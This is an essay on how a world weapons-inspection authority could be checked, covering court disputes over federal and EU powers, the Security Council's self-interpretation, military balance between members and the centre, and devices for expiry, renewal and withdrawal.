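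Letting the members choose the judges does not seem to stop a court from favouring the centre. Madison had counted on the Senate, whose members the state legislatures then elected, to approve only impartial judges. That safeguard ended in 1913, when voters began electing senators directly. But each EU government still nominates a judge to the Court of Justice, for a renewable term of six years, and the Court has favoured the centre. One reason, Brutus suggested, is that judges who enlarge the union's powers also enlarge their own.

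### Refusal by the members

In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government. In response, Madison and Jefferson secretly wrote protests for the legislatures of Virginia and Kentucky. Jefferson's *Kentucky Resolutions* argued that the states had made the Constitution by agreement, so the government it created could not be the final judge of its own powers. A second *Kentucky Resolution*, in 1799, said that a general government with the final say over its own powers would "stop nothing short of despotism". It proposed nullification, by which states would declare an unauthorised federal law void.

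Several northern legislatures replied that the question belonged to the federal courts. Those courts were no help, because Supreme Court justices, who also presided over trials at the time, were sending the government's critics to prison under the act. The abuse ended because Jefferson won the presidency in 1800 and the act expired the following March, not because any arbiter ruled against it. Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under the act.

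John C. Calhoun turned nullification into a procedure. A state convention could suspend a federal law within that state until three-quarters of the states amended the Constitution to grant the disputed power. With 24 states in the union, any seven could make the suspension permanent by refusing the amendment. South Carolina tried this in 1832 against federal tariffs. President Andrew Jackson threatened to enforce the tariffs with troops. Congress authorized him to do so but also lowered the tariffs, and South Carolina withdrew its nullification ordinance. The state had won lower tariffs by risking a war rather than through Calhoun's procedure, which no other state supported.

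Governments can use a right to refuse for any purpose. Wisconsin's judges declared the federal law on returning fugitive slaves void in the 1850s, and a century later southern legislatures claimed a similar right to keep schools segregated. In a world authority of 193 members, Calhoun's rule would let one government stop a search until 145 others overruled it, and 49 friendly governments could protect it indefinitely. Nullification therefore suits an inspectorate poorly, since the government most eager to use it may be the one with the forbidden laboratory.

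### Rival courts

A national court is a more respectable judge than a state convention, and in May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tested how far such a court could go in ruling on the limits of a shared authority's powers. The European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt, to push inflation up towards 2 percent. German complainants said that this was economic policy, over which the EU treaties had given the bank no power. In 2018, at the German judges' request, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on the programme and found it lawful.

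The German judges refused to follow that ruling. According to their summary, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's aim against its effects on savers, tenants and unprofitable companies. They found the Court of Justice's review of this "not comprehensible", and held that both the ECB and the Court had exceeded their powers. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part in the programme unless the ECB produced a proper assessment within three months.

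According to the summary, EU law would lose its uniform force if every member's courts could reject EU acts, but if none could, EU bodies would have exclusive authority over the treaties, even when their reading amounted to rewriting them. The German judges compromised by agreeing to accept any ruling of the Court of Justice that used recognised methods and was not arbitrary, even if they disagreed with it. They then decided that this ruling failed the test, a decision many lawyers thought far too harsh.

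The crisis ended without interrupting the purchases. In June 2020 the ECB's governing council adopted decisions explaining why the programme was proportionate, and the Bundesbank passed the documents, some of them classified, to the German government. The German parliament declared itself satisfied on 2 July. The complainants asked for stricter enforcement, but the judges dismissed the request because the government and parliament had wide discretion over how to comply (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021).

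The European Commission opened a case against Germany in June 2021 and closed it that December. Its reasons, quoted in Giegerich's *All's well that ends well?* (2021), were that Germany had recognised the Court of Justice's decisions as final and promised to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid a repetition. Giegerich points out that those means are limited, because a government cannot tell independent judges how to rule.

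The German court got the ECB to give reasons for its bond purchases but did not reduce the ECB's powers. It got those reasons partly because the ECB relies on national central banks to buy most of the bonds, and the Bundesbank buys the largest share. A world authority that carried out its own decisions could have ignored the ruling.

Italy's Constitutional Court had more success with a less defiant approach. When a ruling from the Court of Justice threatened a right in the Italian constitution, the Italian judges sent the question back and explained their concerns, and the Court of Justice changed its position in 2017. Sarmiento and Weiler present this as the model, though they note that the Italians were "carrying a big stick".

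Poland's dispute with the EU shows the danger of rival courts. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice read them, conflicted with the Polish constitution. The Court of Justice had objected to political control of Polish judges, and the Tribunal was itself under such control. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Poland had broken EU law and that the Tribunal was not an independent court. According to the Court's press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), only the EU's own courts may decide the limits of EU powers, and national judges with doubts about those limits may only refer them to the Court of Justice.

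A former Polish prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). That politician's party had put the irregular judges on the Tribunal, but the complaint is much the same as Kentucky's. EU Law Analysis (2025) makes it more impartially, arguing from the principle of conferral that national constitutional courts must be able to check whether the EU has stayed within its powers. Both sides' positions follow from the treaties, and neither side can make the other give way, so the umpire problem persists in Europe.

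### A council of central and national judges

A few weeks after the German ruling, Sarmiento and Weiler proposed a new chamber of the Court of Justice that would hear only appeals about the extent of EU powers. It would have thirteen members, seven from the Court, including its president, and six from the highest national courts in rotation. A national high court, government or parliament could appeal to it within a year of the Court's original ruling, and the chamber could annul an EU law that seriously breached the limits of those powers.

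Sarmiento and Weiler wanted to require at least eight votes, and perhaps nine, to uphold a disputed law. With eight, the seven EU judges would need the vote of at least one national judge to uphold it, and the six national judges could strike it down by voting together. With nine, five national judges could strike it down. The rule reverses the bias Brutus predicted, because in a close case the power stays with the member states.

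A member could still defy the chamber, but it would find it harder to claim that the centre alone had judged the limits of its own power. Twelve French and German experts took up the idea in 2023 but made the chamber's rulings advisory. Weiler and Sarmiento objected in *The Comeback of the Mixed Chamber* (2023) that this would turn judges into mediators. The EU has adopted neither version. Someone would also have to decide which cases were really about the limits of EU power and so belonged to the chamber, which raises the umpire problem again on a smaller scale.

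A more serious difficulty is that Poland's Tribunal, as one of the 27 highest courts in 2020, could have expected a turn on the chamber. The original plan also gave a seat to the president of whichever court had brought the appeal. In a world council, many national judges would come from countries whose governments control the courts. They might restrain the world authority well enough, but they would judge their own government's laboratory badly. A world version would at least need to exclude judges from the country in dispute. Using AI systems as reviewers would shift the suspicion to whoever chose and trained them.

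### The Security Council as judge of its own mandate

The UN Security Council is the nearest thing to a world authority, and no higher body rules on whether it has exceeded its powers. Under the UN Charter, it may impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a "threat to the peace". The Charter does not define that phrase, and the Council interprets it for itself. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that it had no general power to review the decisions of UN bodies.

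Because of the veto, the UN Security Council identified few threats to the peace during the Cold War. In the 1990s the Council administered territories, drew a border and set up war crimes tribunals. But Marschik's *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (2005) argues that until 2001 it tied each such measure to a particular conflict.

Resolution 1373, which the Council passed seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had no such tie. It set no end date and ordered every state to criminalise financing terrorism and to freeze terrorists' assets. Many of its rules came from a treaty that only four states had ratified. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* quotes the international lawyer Stefan Talmon, who defines the mark of legislation as "the general and abstract character of the obligations imposed". Talmon (2005) recounts in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that Costa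 Rica's delegate said the Council had, for the first time, made law for the rest of the world.

Resolution 1540 followed in 2004. It obliges all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and to control related materials. Pakistan, then on the Council, objected that its fifteen members had no right to legislate for everyone, but voted for the resolution. The resolution addressed a real gap in the treaties, and its subject is close to the weapons inspectorate's. However, nobody in 1945 would have expected the Council's power to respond to a "threat to the peace" to be used to require every country to pass criminal laws.

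Two courts have tried to define the limits of the Council's powers. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. In 1995 the tribunal's appeal judges agreed to consider the argument. They said that the Council must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter and found that it had done so, though a finding against the Council would have abolished their own court.

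The Court of Justice was more independent in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The Council's sanctions committee listed him in 2001 as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the Court annulled the EU measure as it applied to Kadi because it had denied him a hearing and any effective review. The Court stressed that it was judging an EU law and not the Council's resolution.

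The Council did not accept that any court could overrule it, but it created an ombudsperson in 2009 to hear such complaints. From 2011 the ombudsperson's advice to remove a name took effect unless the whole committee opposed it or a member referred the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012. As in Germany, a court's refusal to help carry out a decision led to a better procedure but did not change the underlying power.

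Scholars disagree about how far the Council's power now extends. The legal scholar Sijie Wang denies that it ever acquired a general power to legislate, and says that it has largely avoided legislative resolutions in the past decade. Musmeci's *Taking stock* (2023) describes later general resolutions on foreign terrorist fighters, which many governments welcomed and sponsored. Both accounts fit the explanation that the Council legislated when its five permanent members agreed and mostly stopped when they fell out, so the veto restrained it much more than legal doctrine did.

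### Dividing the authority

Madison's letter offers a better idea than any of his umpires, which is that the branches of one government have to accommodate each other because none can carry out its will alone. Two complete governments don't have to, since each can act on its own, and their disputes can end in force.

A world authority could make every search depend on several bodies. Inspectors could search only if an assembly had listed the material as forbidden, a separate council had ordered the search and a court had issued a warrant. The council would also control any use of force. The court would still be central, but it could no longer expand the authority's powers by itself. By contrast, the Security Council writes the rule, decides who has broken it and orders the response.

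The protection depends on how independently the offices are filled. Suppose one bloc has a 20 percent chance of controlling each of the three bodies. If the chances are independent, it has a 0.8 percent chance of controlling all three. If the same vote fills every office, that chance is 20 percent, and separating the bodies adds no protection.

Poland came close to that second case while all its institutions formally remained in place. Between 2015 and 2023 the Law and Justice party brought the top courts under political control, as TribLive reports, while also holding the government and the presidency. In December 2015 its parliamentary majority elected three judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled the election unconstitutional, but the president swore them in anyway. A year later, eight of the fourteen judges present refused to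 vote on candidates for the Tribunal's presidency, and the process went ahead without them.

The party lost its majority in 2023, but the Tribunal's judges serve nine-year terms. EUalive's *Poland's Constitutional Tribunal crisis deepens* (2026) reported on the dispute as late as November 2026. Long terms protect a bloc's appointees from a new majority just as well as they protect honest judges.

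American experience is more encouraging. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that Congress and the president check each other mainly when different parties control them. Courts are a partial exception. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs in 2026, even though presidents of his own party had appointed six of its nine justices. Life tenure had made the Court independent enough to rule against him.

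Having the assembly and the council represent different constituencies would help at world scale, but only if those constituencies really differed. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, includes more than two-thirds of the UN's members and, with China, about four-fifths of the world's people. If it voted together, it could therefore control both an assembly seated by population and a council with one vote per country, though it often splits on security. Weighting the council by financial contributions would tilt it towards the United States, Europe and Japan. The court could then draw its judges from both groups of countries for single, staggered terms.

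The drawback is deadlock, which in the vaccine laboratory case would help anyone with something to hide. One partial remedy is to let inspectors seal a building at once but enter it only with a warrant. The seal would keep a guilty laboratory from moving its material while the court decided, though a slow ruling would mean some weeks of lost work for an innocent one. Somebody would also have to stop the government from breaking the seal.

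## Can members keep their own armies?

A government that breaks the inspectors' seal on a laboratory will stop only if somebody can force it to. To enforce its rules on every member, the authority must be at least as strong as the strongest one, but if it is stronger than all of them together, it can enforce anything, including rules it had no legal power to make.

In theory, a central force could be strong enough to overpower any single member but weak enough for the members together to overpower it. If we use military spending as a crude measure of strength and set the members' combined forces at 100 units, the United States would have about 37, based on its share of world spending in 2024. A central force of 40 units would then meet both conditions. But if the United States sided with the central force, the two would have 77 units against 63 for everyone else, and the other members' armies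 would no longer protect them.

Nuclear weapons make even this calculation unreliable. North Korea has a tiny share of the world's military strength, but its few dozen warheads would make invading it extremely dangerous for anyone. A central force of any size would face the same problem with any nuclear-armed member.

### Madison's arithmetic

Opponents of the US Constitution feared that a federal army would crush the states. In reply, Madison estimated in *The Federalist 46* (1788) that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its people in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. Nearly half a million militiamen would oppose them, so the states would outnumber the federal army by at least sixteen to one.

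Madison relied on organisation as well as numbers. The state governments would appoint the militia's officers and could organise a common resistance. He thought the peoples of Europe might be able to overthrow their kings with guns alone, and was sure they would succeed if they also had their own local governments to direct them. He also expected most quarrels to end well before a battle, because people would refuse to work with federal officers, state legislatures would obstruct them, and a serious abuse would alarm every state at once.

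The ratio was a fair measure of strength in 1788 because both sides would have carried much the same muskets, and a government that wanted a stronger army had to find more men. Even so, it overstated the militia's strength. Madison cited the recent victory over Britain as proof of what armed citizens could do. But according to the University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias*, other essays in the same series argued that only a professional army can defeat another, and that militias alone would have lost the war.

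Madison also assumed that all thirteen states would be on the same side. In 1861 the regular army had only about 16,000 men, well within Madison's limit, but the loyal states supplied hundreds of thousands of volunteers and the union defeated the states that had seceded. Those states were fighting to keep slavery, so few people now regret the result, but a minority with a just complaint would have been no safer. Members' armies are therefore a good defence against a centre that has offended nearly everyone, but they do little to protect a few members whom the rest are willing to fight.

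Later the states lost control of the militia itself. Laws of 1903 and 1916 turned it into the National Guard. Washington largely pays for and equips the Guard, and the president can call it into federal service. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's Guard to keep nine black pupils out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower put the same soldiers under federal command and sent paratroopers to escort the pupils inside. Constituting America's *Federalist No. 46*, an essay on Madison's argument, adds that troops did less to end the southern governments' formal resistance than a 1964 law that cut off federal education funds to segregated schools.

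The United States now has about 1.3 million full-time military personnel and about 430,000 National Guard members. The full-time force is about 0.4 percent of the population, so Madison's ceiling of 1 percent still holds in peacetime. His ratio of militia to regular troops has reversed because the militia shrank and came under federal control. Firepower also depends much less on the number of soldiers than it did in 1788, and automated forces would weaken the connection further.

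To preserve something like Madison's balance, a world authority would therefore have to leave its members a large share of all troops and let them pay, equip and command those troops themselves.

### A monopoly at the centre

Most federalists of the 1940s preferred to disarm the members. A 1947 international congress of federalists at Montreux wanted countries to keep only the forces they needed for domestic policing. Giuseppe Borgese, the secretary of the Chicago committee, wanted the world republic to have a monopoly on weapons so it could repress "insurrection and separation". Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who proposed a peace force of up to 600,000 people, insisted on complete national disarmament. They argued that if countries kept even a tenth of their 1960 armaments, no practicable world police force could be sure of defeating an aggressor or a revolt. Yunker (2015), in *New Thinking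 on an Old Dream*, quotes all three proposals as examples of what a limited world government should avoid.

A central monopoly is the only one of the main arrangements that could, in principle, compel the United States, Russia or China to obey, but they would first have to disarm voluntarily. After that, members could resist an abusive authority only with their police, their courts and whatever weapons their factories could produce before the peace force arrived.

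### Yunker's federation of armed members

James Yunker, an economist at Western Illinois University, thinks an all-powerful world state would carry an unacceptable risk of totalitarian tyranny. He proposes a Federal Union of Democratic Nations with an elected legislature, its own taxes and a nuclear-armed force about the size of France's or Britain's. Members could keep whatever forces they wanted, including nuclear weapons, and could leave whenever they chose. Yunker links these two rights because a right to leave is of little use to a country that cannot defend its decision.

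He is especially worried that poor countries would use their numbers to tax rich ones heavily, and that the rich ones could not resist or leave. Every law would therefore have to pass two counts of the same vote, one weighted by population and the other by the revenue each district contributes. The union would try to hold its territory together by all means "short of civil war".

France and Britain each account for roughly 2 or 3 percent of world military spending. A force of that size could help a weak government against a militia or secure a laboratory in a small country, but it could not coerce a great power. Yunker accepts that these limits would make the union less effective at first. He hopes that decades of cooperation and very large investments in poor countries would lead to disarmament.

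His plan protects members well against the union, but most of the world's weapons material is in countries that the union could not coerce. The plan would also add another nuclear arsenal. All troops would wear the same uniform, carry similar weapons and formally belong to a single Union Security Force. This might help the union gradually absorb the national armies, much as the US federal government absorbed the state militias.

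### Troops on call

The centre could borrow an army when it needed one instead of keeping its own. Alexander Hamilton thought this would be good for liberty. In *The Federalist 29* he argued that a government able to call on the militia would have less need of its own soldiers, and that making an army unnecessary would prevent one more surely than "a thousand prohibitions upon paper". But in *The Federalist 28* he conceded that a government might need regular troops when a whole territory resisted, because militia might not be enough.

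The UN Charter adopted this arrangement in 1945. Under Article 43, members promised to make troops available to the Security Council through special agreements. The great powers could not agree on how large the contributions should be or where to station them, and no country has ever signed such an agreement.

Later attempts show how much depends on the states that lend the troops. In 1991 a coalition acting with the Council's authority drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and the United States, which badly wanted that result, supplied well over half the troops. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council decided to enlarge its small force there, but all nineteen governments that had promised to keep soldiers on standby for UN operations declined to send them.

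Time's *FREEDOM FROM ATTACK*, an article on international policing, compares a confederation's strength to a loan that the lender can call in at any moment. This protects members against an overbearing centre, because an unpopular operation would get no troops. But people who need help may have to wait for governments with no particular reason to provide it, and an operation against a country that supplies a large share of the soldiers is unlikely.

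The political theorist Luis Cabrera, whom Yunker also quotes, suggests a middle course in which regions would hold most of the forces and a global body might keep a smaller force to support them. This would put help closer to a crisis. But in a region dominated by one great power, the regional force would probably be, in effect, that power's own army.

### Two keys and no army

Daniel Deudney's nuclear union would divide control over its members' own weapons and have no central army. Britain and the United States shared control in a similar way between 1959 and 1963, when British crews manned sixty American Thor missiles in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

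Divided control works only while the country holding the weapon cannot bypass the lock. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers could probably have replaced the controls given enough time. A second key therefore delays a determined government, which is useful if other countries can act during the delay, but it offers no protection against undeclared weapons.

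### Craig's case for a monopoly

The main objection to Deudney rests on the risk of hidden weapons. In 2019 the historian Campbell Craig argued that only a world state with a monopoly over "war-making weaponry" could reliably prevent nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a few can decide a war. A country that gives up its own is therefore at the mercy of one that secretly keeps some. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was too little, although only the United States then had the bomb. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist scholar of the Cold War, told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament would amount to a world government, since nothing weaker could verify and enforce it. Craig concludes that the world state must take possession of every nuclear weapon and have enough power to stop anyone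 building more.

He then asks who would deal with cheats if no such state existed. In his view only the United States could, so an order like Deudney's would in practice be an American one. Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry had also argued for using American influence to spread liberal democracy. Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin refused the Baruch plan. The countries that did join would still need nuclear weapons to deter those outside, and someone to command them, so the original problem would remain.

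Craig considers two ways around this and rejects both. The United States could wait for its rivals to become liberal democracies, but they might never do so, and waiting makes little sense if the danger is urgent. Or it could build forces strong enough to dictate terms, but that might start a nuclear war, and success would produce an American world state. He wants the great powers to negotiate a world state that none of them dominates, and to do it before a nuclear war, which might leave too few people to benefit. He takes the danger of global tyranny seriously, but would rather look for ways to restrain an effective world state than rely on an order that cannot disarm anyone.

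Craig is right that small doubts about cheating could stop countries from disarming, but a monopoly would not remove those doubts. The world state's inspectors would still have to find the hidden bombs, and a country that had kept a dozen could threaten the world state as easily as it could threaten a neighbour. The monopoly does add a force that can retaliate at once and occupy the cheating country's territory.

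His account of the Cold War also counts against his solution. He says neither superpower would submit to a state it could not control, and a state with all the world's nuclear weapons would give them even more reason to refuse.

### Deudney's reply

*The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century* (Beardsworth, Behr and Luke, 2019), the editors' introduction to a journal issue containing articles by Craig and Deudney, presents the two as disagreeing about the political structure that nuclear weapons require. Deudney's main points, as quoted in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), are that all states want to survive physically, whatever their ideology, and that they are therefore much more likely to agree to verified mutual cuts than to create a central body and give it "decisive military power".

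This is a good answer to the charge that only liberal states would join, since the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties without becoming liberal. But it does not explain who would deal with a state that cheats. For that, Deudney's design also needs inspection and the recessed arsenals, in which nuclear states would keep the means of rebuilding their weapons at fortified sites.

Inspectors have a much better chance of finding a new weapons programme than a bomb that already exists. Suppose a programme takes five separate steps, such as mining, enrichment and testing, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of noticing each. If the chances are independent, the programme would go unnoticed only 17 percent of the time (0.7^5). A government that hides finished bombs in a tunnel before the first inventory takes only one step, so at the same odds it would go unnoticed 70 percent of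 the time.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and admitted it in 1993. Inspectors then compared its production records with its remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. Large arsenals are far harder to check. When the US government published its own plutonium accounts in 1996, the books and the measured stock differed by 2.8 tonnes. Measurement errors and material lost in waste probably explain most of the gap, but 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 350 bombs at eight kilograms each.

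Deudney notes that American and Soviet treaties mostly limited missiles and aircraft rather than warheads, and suggests more work on banning ballistic missiles. A warhead can fit in a van, but a new long-range missile needs test flights that other countries can watch. A country that cheated could still send a bomb by ship or lorry, so a missile ban would make hidden warheads less useful but not harmless.

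Recessed arsenals lower the standard that inspectors have to meet. If nine nuclear states each had three fortified sites, a state that cheated would need forty-eight bombs, two per site, to destroy the other eight states' twenty-four sites and prevent them from rebuilding their weapons. With a dozen hidden bombs it could destroy only six sites, and the other eighteen could start producing weapons within weeks. If it had hidden 350, it could destroy all twenty-four and have about 300 bombs left.

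Members therefore need to know only that any hidden stock is too small to win a war, which is less than the certainty the Joint Chiefs demanded. They could keep more sites until their inventories improved. But the cheat could still destroy several cities before anyone could retaliate, and a government might reasonably prefer its present arsenal to that risk.

Accurate inspection may also fail to reassure a government that has already made up its mind. In March 2003 inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own searches later confirmed that Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons.

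### Why nuclear states might still refuse

Payne (2023), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, objects that nuclear disarmament would need unprecedented and lasting cooperation among states. He says its advocates only replace the question of how to disarm with the question of how governments would become so cooperative. His objection applies to both Craig and Deudney, but the problem is worse for Craig because countries can cut arsenals in small steps and stop if a rival cheats, whereas at some point they would have to hand a world state more force than they kept.

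Lewis-Jones offers a different reason for the lack of progress. He argues that nuclear states keep their weapons partly because they have come to see themselves as nuclear powers, even though the weapons endanger their survival. If so, better inspections would not be enough. Ukraine's experience suggests a simpler explanation. It sent its warheads to Russia by 1996 in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Whether or not Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal, the invasions are likely to make other governments wary of disarming.

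### Which dangers each arrangement can police

| Arrangement | Small states and private groups | Nuclear-armed great powers | Members' protection against the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central monopoly after disarmament | Can compel them | Can compel them once they have disarmed | Weak |
| Small central force, armed members | Can compel many of them | Cannot compel them | Strong for large members |
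| National contingents on call | Can compel them if enough members send troops | Cannot compel them without risking nuclear war | Strong unless most members side with the centre |
| Split control, no central force | Relies on national police | Can delay the use of declared weapons | Strong |

Members can safely keep their armies if the threat is a small country's secret enrichment plant. A modest central force or a few willing contingents would be enough to deal with it, provided no great power protected the country. The same is true of a terrorist group, which local police can handle if their government is willing. Contingents could also be used against wars of conquest between smaller states, although Rwanda shows why it would be unwise to depend on them entirely. A small permanent force could act first while governments decided whether to send more.

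None of the arrangements that leave great powers armed can force one of them to admit inspectors. With nuclear weapons, the other members can at least rebuild their own and restore deterrence. They have much less to fall back on against an engineered pathogen, because a second pathogen would not protect anyone from the first, and an army that arrived after its release would be too late. If a great power shut inspectors out of a biological laboratory, the other countries could impose sanctions, watch for outbreaks and prepare vaccines, but they could not safely enter by force.

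## Can a world authority be made to expire, or be left by its members?

Members that cannot safely fight a world authority might still arrange to end it or leave it. Founders can set a fixed term or grant members a right of withdrawal. They can also use an interim charter, which starts the authority on temporary terms and obliges members to negotiate lasting ones, or a dissolution procedure, which lets members close it together. These four devices differ most in what happens if members take no action.

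| Device | If nobody acts | Who must act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The authority ends | Enough members to renew it |
| Interim charter | The temporary terms usually continue | Enough members to agree on new ones |
| Right of withdrawal | Every member stays | The member that wants to leave |
| Dissolution procedure | The authority continues | Enough members to close it |

Agreement among many governments is hard to get, so whoever benefits from inaction has a large advantage. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was deliberately designed to use this. American negotiators feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the UN sanctions it lifted, so they made restoration the default. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a veto could only help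 to restore them. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

### Ending on a date

Six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 under a treaty set to last fifty years, which expired on schedule on 23 July 2002. According to CVCE, a digital archive on European integration, the members had decided in the early 1990s to move its work gradually to the European Community. The European Community also took over assets of about €1.6 billion and used the income for research, according to European Sources Online. The expiry went smoothly because this second body was already in place, with the same members and, since 1967, the same executive. The case shows that an expiry clause can take effect on time, though the members kept regulating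 coal and steel together.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, had a weaker time limit. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, the treaty called for a conference after 25 years to choose, by majority, between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Both options kept the treaty in force, and the text did not specify what would happen if neither won a majority. Rauf and Johnson (1995) count about 80 countries that spoke for indefinite extension and ten that spoke against it.

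The deadline gave the dissatisfied countries some leverage. The Arab states, led by Egypt, made their agreement to an extension depend on commitments about Israel's nuclear weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. They got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the conference then extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. After that, the Arab states no longer had an extension to withhold, and the conference on the Middle East that the parties later promised for 2012 never met.

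A short term is no safeguard if the official who holds the powers can renew it. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it by giving notice. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency early, but since 1985 this has required a law, which the president can veto. Three surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, by contrast, needed a new act of Congress to continue, and they lapsed in March 2020 when politicians could not agree on one. A world authority's term should therefore be renewed by its members' legislatures, not by its own council.

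### Intelsat's temporary terms

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States wanted to start quickly with a small group of allies. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the allies accepted terms that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' shares kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. Comsat, a private company that Congress had set up, managed the satellites.

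The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. It set January 1970 as the target for new terms. But the interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them, so delay preserved the American majority. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target. It capped the American vote at 40 percent and ended Comsat's management after a transition.

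The United States could have blocked the new terms, because they needed the approval of members with two thirds of the investment. Forethought's history suggests that it accepted them because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, which an imposed system would have spoiled, and because other governments had to build or permit the ground stations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) copies the device in a draft AI treaty. A great power would probably be slower to give up its majority in a security authority, because it would be risking more than influence over telephone traffic.

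### How often international organisations die

International organisations end more often than scholars used to assume. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 bodies that governments created between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Only four ended because their treaties expired. Members formally dissolved 58 and let 48 fall into disuse, while most of the others merged with another organisation or handed their work to a successor. The 218 had lasted 23 years on average, but this is not a life expectancy because it excludes the organisations that survived. Large bodies are less likely to end, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds only 21 deaths among the major ones since 1815.

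Being global would help a world authority over weapons survive, but dealing with security would make it more vulnerable. European organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Security organisations were about 80 percent more likely to die than economic ones, if mergers and successions do not count as deaths, and governments tended not to replace those that died. Deaths also rose sharply around the world wars. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 died during the First World War or in the decade after it, including both security organisations. A weapons authority might therefore collapse when relations between the great powers break down, which is when people would need it most.

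The figures are much less informative about whether members could close an authority that resisted, because few of these organisations had any means of resisting. The European Commission of the Danube had more than most. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that it had its own ships, police and courts, and an independent income from shipping dues. Its founders gave it two years in 1856. They extended it repeatedly, and in 1883 they reversed the original default by agreeing that from 1904 it would continue for three years at a time unless a member gave notice that it wanted changes. The commission lasted until the eve of the Second World War, when the Western powers lost control of the river.

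### The right to leave

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member leave two years after giving notice, even without a withdrawal agreement. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and, after three extensions, left in January 2020. The process was expensive and bitter, but nobody used military force to stop it.

The US Constitution has no clause on secession. Abraham Lincoln argued that even if the union were only a contract, one party could not cancel it alone. Secessionists compared the union to a treaty between sovereign states, which they thought any of them could renounce, as FindLaw's *Does the Constitution Permit the Blue States to Secede?* explains. After the Union army had won the Civil War, the Supreme Court agreed with Lincoln in *Texas v. White* (1869), holding that a state could leave only by revolution or with the consent of the others.

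The Soviet constitution guaranteed a right to secede, but for decades the Communist Party made it meaningless. There was no procedure for using it until 1990, after Lithuania had already declared independence. The new law required approval by two thirds of a republic's voters and a transition of up to five years. Moscow blockaded Lithuania, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in Vilnius. The republics left later that year because the central government was collapsing. The written right mattered far less than whether the central government had an army that would obey it, and the EU had no such army.

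The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1991), in *Constitutionalism and Secession*, argued against writing a right to secede into a constitution. If a region can lawfully leave, any ordinary dispute can become a dispute about the union's survival. A region that the others cannot do without can demand concessions in return for staying. The others then have less reason to compromise or invest in common projects, since the union may not last. Sunstein accepted that secession is sometimes morally justified, but thought founders should bind themselves against it, as they do against other tempting choices. Leventoglu and Vanberg say a similar worry about "threat bargaining" is common among scholars.

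Defenders of exit reply that the threat to leave makes the central authority behave better. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on constitutions, notes that a minority may refuse to join a state without some guarantee of good treatment, which a right to secede could provide. Ethiopia's constitution includes such a right, possibly for this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Secession*. The right did not prevent a civil war in the Tigray region from 2020 to 2022. Countries with a constitutional right to secede break up more often, but less violently. A constitution that doesn't mention secession may be the worst choice, because both sides can then claim that the law supports them, as the American North and South did in 1861.

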